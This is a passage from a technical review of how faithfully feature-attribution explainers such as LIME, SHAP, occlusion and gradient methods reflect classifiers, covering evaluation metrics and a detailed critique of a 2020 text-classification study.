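Occlusion agrees with the plain gradient in these examples, while Shapley values agree with Integrated Gradients. So knowing whether an explainer uses gradients isn't enough to predict its attributions. Here it matters more whether the explainer covers only the neighbourhood of the full input or everything between the input and the baseline.

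These matches do not hold for every score function. For s(x) = x² at x = 3, occlusion gives 9, the fall in score when x is set to 0, while the slope is 6. For a score of x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values are 1/3 each, but unweighted LIME gives 1/4 each, which adds up to 0.75 rather than the score of 1.

Lundberg and Lee asked people to explain a sickness score that is 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, occlusion gives each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score to 5. The Shapley values are +1 each. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This agreement supports the plausibility of SHAP rather than its faithfulness, since −3 accurately reflects the effect of removing one symptom.

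### Where the errors come from

A linear surrogate may be unable to fit the model's scores closely. In the interaction example, the unweighted fit used every possible mask, yet the surrogate misses each of the eight scores by 0.75. Its R², the share of the variation in the scores that it reproduces, is 0.71. Patel measured a median R² of about 0.54 for LIME on a random forest that uses 12 census features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that R² can be negative when the surrogate predicts worse than a constant would.

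One response is to use a more flexible surrogate. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), a non-linear version of LIME had significantly smaller prediction errors than the original for three types of classifier on data about diabetes and wine. More flexible surrogates are usually harder to interpret, however.

Random sampling adds noise, so two runs of LIME on the same input can give different attributions. Patel reran LIME and KernelSHAP on 120 people from the census data. The attribution for age typically changed by 0.44% of the total attribution between runs of LIME and by 0.09% between runs of KernelSHAP. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. These changes are small, and the top three features typically stayed the same. The comparison favors KernelSHAP, which had twelve times as many model evaluations. Using more masks reduces this error,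 but the number needed grows with the number of features.

Stability alone, however, is weak evidence of fidelity. An explainer that gave every feature the same score every time would be perfectly stable, even if the model relied on some features more than others. *ABLE* (2025) rightly lists stability and fidelity as separate requirements.

The kernel width is a harder problem because more computation doesn't fix it. In the interaction example, using all eight masks, the coefficient for x1 is 1.69 with σ = 2, 2.19 with σ = 1 and 2.95 with σ = 0.5. As the width shrinks, LIME's coefficient moves from the Shapley value towards the occlusion value. Each coefficient correctly describes a different neighbourhood. A common default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which doesn't depend on the classifier. *Regional Explanations* (2026) calls the width especially hard to tune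 when there are many features. People can adjust the width until the explanation looks right, which optimises plausibility.

The baseline matters as much here as it did for Integrated Gradients. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that covers parts of the image with random pixels instead of a grey square. A classifier may react to a grey square as an object or to random pixels as a texture, so the two can give different maps. KernelSHAP uses background examples as its baseline. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a feature with an average value gets zero however large its weight.

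How features are grouped can completely change their attributions. If x1 and x2 in the saturation example are occluded as a single unit, that unit gets the full point, although each feature got nothing separately. For images, the size of the occluding square can change the result in the same way. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 because the map looked reasonably sharp and smooth, which is again a judgement of appearance. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No choice of superpixels can explain that label, because sepia is a property of the whole picture.

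Finally, the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Deleting random words leaves broken sentences. KernelSHAP can combine one person's age with another person's marital status, and LIME varies columns independently even when they are closely related. The classifier still scores these inputs, but it wasn't trained to handle them, so its behaviour on them may be only weakly related to its behaviour on real cases.

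*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) cites an attack that exploits this weakness. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that made prejudiced decisions about real people but followed a harmless rule whenever its built-in detector flagged an altered input. LIME and SHAP then explained the harmless rule. A dishonest developer can therefore attack either kind of explainer, since the facade network misleads gradient methods by being steep around real inputs, while this classifier misleads LIME and SHAP by behaving differently far away from them.

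### Predicting well and crediting the wrong feature

A surrogate can predict a classifier's scores well and still misrepresent how the classifier reaches them. Many papers nevertheless treat this predictive accuracy, called surrogate fidelity, as faithfulness. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a credit-scoring model that has learned to give low scores to everyone from a particular ethnic group, most of whom also have low incomes. A surrogate that uses income and ignores ethnicity can then predict the model's scores well, but its explanation makes a biased model look unbiased.

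Suppose, as an invented example, that the model's score depends only on group membership, half of the sampled applicants belong to the group, half have low incomes, and group membership and low income coincide for 95 of every 100 applicants. A surrogate based on income alone would have an R² of 0.81, far better than the 0.54 that Patel measured for LIME, so the fit would give the user no reason to suspect the surrogate.

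Only the other five applicants distinguish the two explanations. An explainer that varies income and ethnicity independently creates many more such cases and so has a better chance of finding the real cause, but many of the applicants it creates are unusual. The usual remedy is to sample realistic applicants, but this preserves the correlation, and Potyka and colleagues point out that it can make it harder to find which of two correlated features the classifier uses.

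Patel's main experiment shows another limit of R² as a check. Patel sorted people's ages into a few bins before passing them to an unchanged random forest. With three equal-width bins, the age attribution moved by 59 times the run-to-run noise for KernelSHAP and 3.2 times for LIME, while LIME's median R² stayed at about 0.54. Part of the movement was legitimate, because the forest received different ages. But fewer than 6% of the predicted classes changed, and anyone monitoring only the predictions or the surrogate's fit would have missed the shift in the explanations.

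### Tests on models with known effects

A ground-truth test avoids these substitutes by using a classifier whose workings are known. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one in 2016 with sparse logistic regressions and decision trees trained on book and DVD reviews. Each classifier used at most ten features for any review, and each LIME explanation listed ten. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features the classifiers used, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews.

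This was good early evidence, but the task was easy. The test measured only how many of the right words appeared in the explanation, not their order, signs or score sizes. One of the rival methods used gradients and did poorly, but it took gradients of a smooth approximation to the whole classifier, not of the classifier itself, so the result is weak evidence about gradient-based explainers. Another rival, which removed words greedily one at a time, did badly on the decision trees, where changing a single word often had no effect. The same problem arises in the saturation example.

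Later tests used harder models. Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas with known contributions, such as x1 + exp(x4) + log(x1·x4) + x4/x1, and compared the explanations with the true values. All the explainers got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. KernelSHAP did best and produced an explanation for 91% of the formulas. LIME produced one for only 39%, often because its altered inputs fell outside the range where a formula was valid.

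Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models and neural networks on real data. They measured error as a cosine distance, which is 0 when an attribution points in the right direction and 1 when it is unrelated to the truth. On the tabular datasets on house prices, reoffending and credit, KernelSHAP's average error never exceeded 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. The test's design helped KernelSHAP somewhat, because the formulas had independent features, as KernelSHAP assumes. Where features interacted, the test also compared only their combined contribution, so dividing the credit badly within the group didn't raise an explainer's error.

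Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, saw a similar difference when a logistic regression predicted deaths in hospital from clinical notes. On the one note they show, SHAP's top features matched the true ones, except that SHAP left out the token that stands for any number and included "coumadin", which was not among the true ones. LIME shared only two features with the true list, "intubated" and "unrespons". A single note is too little evidence to conclude that SHAP generally matches the true features better than LIME.

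Potyka and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They trained logistic regressions on three datasets and computed the rank correlation between each explainer's attributions and the model's weights:

| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.272 |

The comparison that makes SHAP look useless here is unfair. A weight is a sensitivity, whereas SHAP estimates a contribution, which also depends on how far the feature is from its average. Even exact SHAP values could therefore rank the features quite differently from the weights. The gradient's perfect score is also uninformative, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its weights multiplied by a common factor. Carmichael and Scheirer's finding that KernelSHAP won is compatible with Potyka and colleagues' finding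 that LIME beat SHAP, because the first study tested contributions and the second tested sensitivities.

*Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, by Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, tests LIME and KernelSHAP on models of varying complexity. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so the weights for a region can serve as the ground truth. Sun and colleagues trained small networks with between 11 and 634 regions on German credit data, and measured the share of the top five features that each explainer ranked in the correct position. With 634 regions, the share was 0.128 for LIME and 0.188 for KernelSHAP. The two explainers also diverged from each other, and neither was consistently better.

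The decline is steep even though these networks had only two layers of 20 units. But the more complex networks were also badly overfitted, and the test again used local weights as the ground truth. A plain gradient would have scored perfectly, because inside a region the gradient equals those weights. The results therefore show that LIME and KernelSHAP estimate the gradient poorly in a complicated network, which is a problem only if the user wanted the gradient.

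### Correct attributions that reveal little

Even an attribution with no estimation error may not help a user learn how the classifier treats other inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They imagine a user who knows what type of model made a prediction and then receives an explanation. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the user would otherwise consider possible.

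By this standard, exact SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. They depend on the model's average score and on its scores for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can behave in any way on a finite sample of other inputs and still produce the same SHAP values. The values become informative if the user knows an upper limit on the tree's depth.

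Correlated features cause problems for SHAP even with simple models. In one example from Günther and colleagues, two features are always equal, so all real data lie on a diagonal line. SHAP values also depend on the model's scores for combinations off the line, which never occur. They prove that two models can therefore have the same SHAP values but different predictions on real data, because differences in their scores off the line can offset the differences on it.

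Gradients have the same limitation. They are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any slope at one point and behave differently a short distance away. They become informative when both the slope and its rate of change are bounded.

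## How faithfulness is scored

Most faithfulness tests alter some of the features, run the classifier again and compare the change in its score with the change the attribution implies. Ground-truth tests instead compare the attribution with known feature effects. In the formulas below, removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value.

### The deletion curve

A deletion test removes features from the highest attribution down and records the score after each removal. If s₀ is the original score and sₖ is the score after the top k of d features have gone, plotting sₖ against k gives the deletion curve. The area under it is

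area = (s₀ + s₁)/2 + (s₁ + s₂)/2 + … + (s₍d₋₁₎ + s₍d₎)/2.

When the most important features come first, the score falls early and the area is small. The interaction example, s(x) = 3·x1·x2 + x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, gives these results:

| Order of removal | Scores | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 4, 3, 0, 0 | 5 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 3 |

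The first ranking looks more faithful than the second, which is reasonable because x3 is worth only one point. But the third ranking scores best. After x1 is removed, removing x2 changes nothing, so ranking x3 above x2 improves the score, even though x1 and x2 play identical roles in the model. Every explainer in the earlier tables gave x1 and x2 equal attributions, both above x3, so none could reach an area of 3. A deletion test measures how well a ranking works as an order of removal, which is not quite the same as how much each feature matters. It also ignores the sizes of the attributions.

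Researchers compute the test in several ways. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, average the scores after each removal. They also run the test backwards, from the lowest attribution up, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use the average fall in the score, known as the area over the perturbation curve:

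AOPC = (1/d) × [(s(x) − s₁) + … + (s(x) − s₍d₎)].

Higher is better here. The three rankings in the table get 3.33, 3 and 3.67, so their order stays the same.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020 for text classifiers. Both metrics score a set of features R, usually the k features with the highest attributions:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

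sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should greatly lower the probability of the predicted class. Sufficiency should be low, because keeping only those features should leave that probability nearly unchanged. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) average each metric over four set sizes, from 5% to 50% of the words. Edin and colleagues average over every possible size, so two papers can calculate "comprehensiveness" differently.

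In the interaction example, the two metrics disagree about which feature is the best single choice:

| Set R | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| x3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| x1 and x2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| x1 and x3 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Removing x1 destroys the interaction, but x1 achieves nothing alone, so it scores better than x3 on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. The metrics also disagree about pairs of features. Comprehensiveness is better for x1 and x3, because removing them removes the whole score, while sufficiency is better for x1 and x2, which keep three of the four points. Noise and estimation error can't explain these reversals, because we know exactly how this three-feature model works. DeYoung and colleagues used probabilities rather than raw scores, but dividing everything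 by 4 would put the scores between 0 and 1 without changing the rankings.

### Infidelity and the prediction gaps

The metrics so far use only the order of the features. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, also uses the sizes and signs of the attributions. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the fall in the score with the fall that the attributions predict:

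infidelity = average of (a₁·I₁ + … + a₍d₎·I₍d₎ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Lower infidelity is better. If each change removes one randomly chosen feature of the interaction example, the attribution (3, 3, 1) predicts every fall in the model's output correctly and gets an infidelity of 0, while (1.5, 1.5, 1) gets 1.5. If each change removes a random set of features, with all eight sets equally likely, the scores become 2.25 and 1.125 respectively, so the choice of changes can affect which explainer scores better.

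The prediction gaps use small nudges. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software package for testing explainers on tabular data, define them as

PGI(k) = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ has noise added to the top k features

PGU(k) = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ has noise added to all the other features.

PGI is the prediction gap on important features, and PGU is the gap on unimportant ones. The noise is small and Gaussian, s is a probability, and the reported figure combines the results for every k. A good attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

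PGI and PGU depend heavily on the size of the noise. In the interaction example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a PGI of about 0.24 when x1 is the top feature and 0.08 when x3 is. The PGU is about 0.25 for x1 and 0.34 for x3, so x1 scores better on both metrics, although comprehensiveness and sufficiency gave conflicting results for it. Noise this small never switches the interaction off, so the prediction gaps come close to measuring sensitivity. In the saturation example, where s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the same noise practically never brings the sum below the ceiling, so both gaps are zero for every attribution and can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

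### Comparing attributions with known effects

OpenXAI also includes ground-truth tests, which use the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct answer. The simplest is feature agreement:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. Two further measures use all the features: the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that the attribution puts in the correct order. The stricter measures can give the same attributions much lower scores. On a dataset about home-equity loans, Agarwal and colleagues report a feature agreement of 0.91 for LIME but a rank agreement of 0.68.

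The coefficients are again sensitivities, so these tests can penalise an accurate estimate of contributions.

Some researchers get their ground truth from artificial data instead. They generate labels by a known rule, train a model on them and score explanations by how well they match the rule. But the model may have learned a different rule. Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model could use C and D and still be very accurate, and the test would mark an explainer wrong for correctly naming C and D. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues generate data with independent features in well-separated clusters, and prove that the most accurate model for such data must follow the rule. However, the proof doesn't cover every trained model, and real features are rarely independent.

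### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two. They construct a model with four features and a score of 20 at the input, and compare three attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, R contains the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
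|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one metric. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so such drops can't explain the conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity imperfectly, because a list of attribution scores can be interpreted in several ways. The scores could predict how far the model's output will fall when each feature is removed, or they could only rank the features. The top features could be those that are necessary for the prediction, or those that are enough to support it. "Faithful" means that the interpretation is accurate, but each metric tests a different interpretation. The metrics also differ in which altered inputs they use and how they combine the results.

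If this is right, a choice of metric has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, calculates Shapley values and reports the factors with the largest values. This setting gives two reasons to prefer a reference close to the approval threshold over a very strong applicant. A notice should help applicants see where they fell short, and one example in the official guidance uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

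The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions between factors. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the model's estimate of risk by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The two interacting factors have Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If an applicant's credit use was recorded wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail when two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so neither would appear on the notice.

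Tests on real networks also find that faithfulness metrics disagree. Gevaert and colleagues compared a wide range of metrics on eight image datasets and concluded that the metrics measure different properties of an attribution. Results on one dataset often did not hold on another, so they recommend rerunning the tests for each new use. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that results depend heavily on whether a test replaces removed pixels with zeros or with random noise.

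In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the metrics. They wrote ten in a common notation and proved that an attribution would be the best on all ten if its sums tracked the model's responses as closely as possible for every collection of removed sets. The proof assumes that such an attribution exists, and in the interaction example it doesn't. Removing x1 and x3 lowers the model's output by 4 points while removing x1 and x2 lowers it by 3, so x3 would need a higher attribution than x2. But removing x2 alone lowers it by 3 points and removing x3 alone lowers it by 1, which would require the reverse.

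Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce attributions, and it had the best overall results on the ten metrics across 12 tasks. But they trained it to maximise the kind of correlation that four of the metrics measure, and used all ten to select its training examples. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the network's explanations are more faithful than it is that an explainer can learn to do well on these metrics.

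Some definitions of faithfulness don't involve removing features. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines consistency as the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its attributions add up to the score minus a constant, so identical explanations imply identical scores. A gradient isn't perfectly consistent, because it leaves out the constant. In a linear model every input has the same gradient, so if half the inputs fall in each class, the gradient's consistency is only 0.5. The same gradient would score perfectly on a ground-truth test based on the model's weights. Explanations made up of precise numbers rarely repeat, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can then verify consistency from a sample of inputs.

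### Inputs the model never saw

Like LIME and SHAP, most of these tests run the classifier on inputs unlike its training data. The score may therefore fall because the test removed important information or just because the input looks strange. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels for this reason, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

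Hase and colleagues agree that such inputs are a problem but find the usual explanation incomplete. They argue that, for one trained model, the reason the score fell is clear, because the test replaced some features and the model responded. Asking how it would have responded to familiar inputs is, they argue, asking about a different model. Their own objection is that the resulting explanations don't tell people what they expect to learn. Suppose a language model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and an explainer replaces each word with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word. Every attribution then depends on the model's output for the mask token. Because that token never appeared in the model's training data for the task, the output depends mainly on the model's starting weights and training settings. People expect the attribution to reflect what the model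 learned about words, so Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned". The same objection applies to a metric that uses mask tokens.

### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues responded with a test called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the pixels in each image, from the highest attribution down, with the average colour.
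3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attributions.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested retraining after feature removal on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. The features were removed in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so an ordinary deletion test would have rewarded a completely wrong ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and removal of the informative ones began.

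On three large image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random, and SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and another that takes their variance. Squaring the attributions before ranking them, without averaging, put the three basic methods slightly ahead of random choice. Squaring removes the sign, so the basic methods probably failed partly because they ranked pixels with strong negative scores last.

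The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. A more basic weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the test evaluates a different network from the one that produced the attributions. In the invented credit example from the previous section, the model's score depends only on group membership, which matches low income for 95 of every 100 applicants. A model retrained without group membership could use income and reproduce 95% of the decisions. ROAR would show only a small loss in accuracy, even though the explanation correctly identified the only feature the original model used. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because they think it measures which features are informative in the data, not which ones the model relies on. They add that the retrained network can learn from the removal itself, for example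 by recognizing a bird from the shape of the grey patch that covers it.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised for a workshop in 2026) tested ROAR by blurring attribution maps before using them in the metric. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add information about the network, and a sound test shouldn't systematically reward it. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the result in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had already reported a similar effect in 2021, when smoothing raised the ROAR result of its own explainer to the level of two rivals with smoother maps.

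The likely cause is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a bird dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed, although neither removal depended on the network or the bird. The shape of the removed area may therefore explain some of the lead of the two SmoothGrad relatives, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

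### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete texts as well as full ones, so that a metric can later remove words without giving the model a kind of input it never saw in training. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. Unlike ROAR, the method evaluates individual explanations of the same model that made the predictions.

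The main limitation is that the model has to be trained this way from the beginning. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use the method without changing the model and possibly the reasons for its decisions. Training with random masks also may not fully prepare the model for a test in which an explainer removes the most informative words. Hase and colleagues claim only to reduce, not eliminate, the influence of starting weights and training settings.

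### Comparing scores across models

Comparing deletion scores between models causes a separate problem. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that each have four features and output 1 when every feature equals 1. The weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) in the first model and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the second. The true contributions are known, and they give a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model concentrates its weight on fewer features, so its output falls faster as features are deleted.

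Real classifiers differ even more. On short Yelp reviews, the highest AOPC that any ranking could reach was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A result of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models. Their remedy is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

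normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

In the interaction example, AOPC can range from 3 to 3.67, so the ranking x1, x2, x3, with an AOPC of 3.33, gets a normalised score of 0.5. The true contributions get a normalised score of 1 in both linear models.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, and 12 words can be removed in about 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore also use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. For BERT, this search took about a minute for a text of 100 words and ten minutes for one of 512. Keeping five orders at each step was enough for most datasets, but a set of news articles needed 1,000.

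Normalisation often changed which model looked most faithful. On the news articles, the rank correlation between the models' comprehensiveness before and after normalisation was only 0.25. The ranking of explainers within a single model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Raw scores are therefore usually good enough to compare a gradient-based explainer with LIME on one model. Averaging raw scores over several models is less reliable, because models with a wider range of possible scores have more influence on the average.

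## The text-classification study behind the claim

Atanasova and colleagues presented their study in November 2020 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They varied the kind of explainer, the task and the type of network, whereas earlier evaluations had usually varied at most two of these.

### Datasets, networks and explainers

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Test examples | F1, BERT | F1, CNN | F1, LSTM |
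|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 27 | 9,824 | 0.892 | 0.768 | 0.793 |
| Film reviews | Sentiment | 835 | 199 | 0.856 | 0.773 | 0.567 |
| Tweets | Sentiment | 21 | 2,748 | 0.781 | 0.730 | 0.727 |

F1 combines precision and recall into a single score, where 1 is perfect. The CNN, a convolutional network, applies small filters to groups of neighbouring words. The LSTM processes the text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. BERT is a Transformer, which can use information from all the other words when it processes each word. It has 110 million parameters and was a standard choice in 2020, but today's leading language models are far larger. Atanasova and colleagues trained five copies of each network from different random seeds and averaged the results.

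The study tested three gradient-based explainers: the plain gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation. Each came in two versions, one that averaged the scores across a word's embedding dimensions and one that took their L2 norm. The study also tested LIME, occlusion and Shapley value sampling. It did not include Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP, so it provides no direct evidence about either.

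The L2 version of gradient times input takes the norm of the products instead of adding them up, so it discards the sign of the word's contribution. For "dull" in the earlier example, the products are (2, 2, 1, −1), with an average of 1 and a norm of about 3.2.

The study measured faithfulness with a deletion test. It masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10% and computed the area under the network's performance curve, so lower scores are better. The paper's formula uses the drop in performance, which would make higher scores better, but the published numbers fit only the area under performance itself. A score of 38 therefore means roughly that F1 averaged 0.38 across the masking steps. Because F1 compares predictions with the correct labels, the test measures the network's accuracy, not its confidence in its own prediction.

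### The faithfulness scores

These are the scores for BERT, with the standard deviation over the five copies in brackets:

| Explainer | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56.05 (±0.71) | 49.26 (±1.94) | 56.45 (±2.37) |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 38.01 (±2.19) | 49.05 (±9.16) | 39.29 (±3.14) |
| Plain gradient, average | 37.98 (±2.18) | 49.32 (±9.01) | 39.20 (±3.06) |
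| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.05 (±2.29) | 50.22 (±8.85) | 37.04 (±2.69) |
| Gradient times input, average | 56.98 (±1.89) | 64.47 (±8.70) | 55.52 (±2.59) |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 38.01 (±2.19) | 49.47 (±8.89) | 39.26 (±3.18) |
| Guided backpropagation, average | 53.43 (±1.00) | 67.68 (±6.94) | 57.56 (±2.60) |
| LIME | 48.14 (±10.8) | 59.04 (±13.7) | 42.17 (±7.89) |
| Occlusion | 55.24 (±3.77) | 69.00 (±6.22) | 52.23 (±4.29) |
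| Shapley value sampling | 56.05 (±0.71) | 65.84 (±11.8) | 52.99 (±4.24) |

On e-SNLI and the tweets, the gradient methods with an L2 norm score far above random order, occlusion and Shapley value sampling score level with it or barely above it, and LIME falls in between. LIME's scores vary widely from one copy of BERT to the next. It trails the plain gradient by 10.1, 10.0 and 2.9 points on the three datasets, but its standard deviation is larger than the gap each time.

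The case against LIME is much clearer for the two older types of network:

| Explainer | CNN, e-SNLI | CNN, reviews | CNN, tweets | LSTM, e-SNLI | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 34.16 | 49.04 | 35.67 | 38.26 | 36.22 | 37.23 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 31.55 | 49.20 | 35.86 | 37.95 | 36.03 | 36.75 |
| Gradient times input, average | 47.06 | 62.05 | 64.45 | 49.52 | 43.57 | 48.71 |
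| LIME | 56.16 | 59.09 | 65.78 | 51.93 | 44.41 | 54.95 |
| Occlusion | 54.32 | 59.86 | 61.17 | 54.73 | 45.01 | 48.68 |
| Shapley value sampling | 51.78 | 59.69 | 64.72 | 51.05 | 44.05 | 53.97 |

In all nine combinations of network and dataset, a gradient method with an L2 norm scores best. This supports the claim for these methods, but not for gradient methods in general. Averaged gradient times input, for example, scores 56.98 on e-SNLI with BERT, slightly worse than random order.

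Film reviews are another exception. BERT's best gradient score is 49.05, compared with 49.26 for random order, and the CNN's best gradient score is 49.04. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that long texts make reviews harder to explain. That may be right, but the reviews also had by far the smallest test set, at 199 examples, so a few changed predictions can move the score.

They also suggest that explainers work better on small, simple networks than on large ones, since the CNN often had the lowest scores. These scores can't really show this, because the CNN starts from a lower F1 than BERT on every dataset, and a curve that starts lower tends to have less area under it, whatever the explainer. In an extreme case, the LSTM on film reviews had an F1 of 0.567 after training and 0.363 without any training, so its score of 36 reflects the weak network as much as the gradient. Edin and colleagues'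 objection to comparing raw deletion scores across models applies here too.

The paper's table has only one row of random scores for three networks with quite different accuracies, so that row can't be the right reference point for all of them. Shapley value sampling on e-SNLI with BERT also has the same score and standard deviation as the random row, 56.05 (±0.71), which looks like a copying error.

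### What the overall averages hide

The study measured five properties of attributions, including faithfulness. It measured plausibility by how well the attributions agreed with the words that people had marked as important. Two consistency measures tested whether similar activity inside the network goes with similar attributions, one across copies of a network and the other across inputs. The fifth property, confidence indication, was how well the attributions predict the network's confidence.

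Atanasova and colleagues rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and LIME came first in two. One was the CNN on tweets, where LIME's average of 0.681 beat every gradient method. But its faithfulness score of 65.78 (lower is better) was the worst of all the explainers and well above the 56.45 for random order. Comparing the explainers on faithfulness therefore requires the separate scores in the appendix.

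The averages also include a score for agreement with human annotators. On e-SNLI with BERT, gradient times input with an L2 norm scored 0.624 on this measure, against 0.465 for LIME and 0.297 for random scores. Atanasova and colleagues warn against confusing this agreement with faithfulness and note that the two don't always go together.

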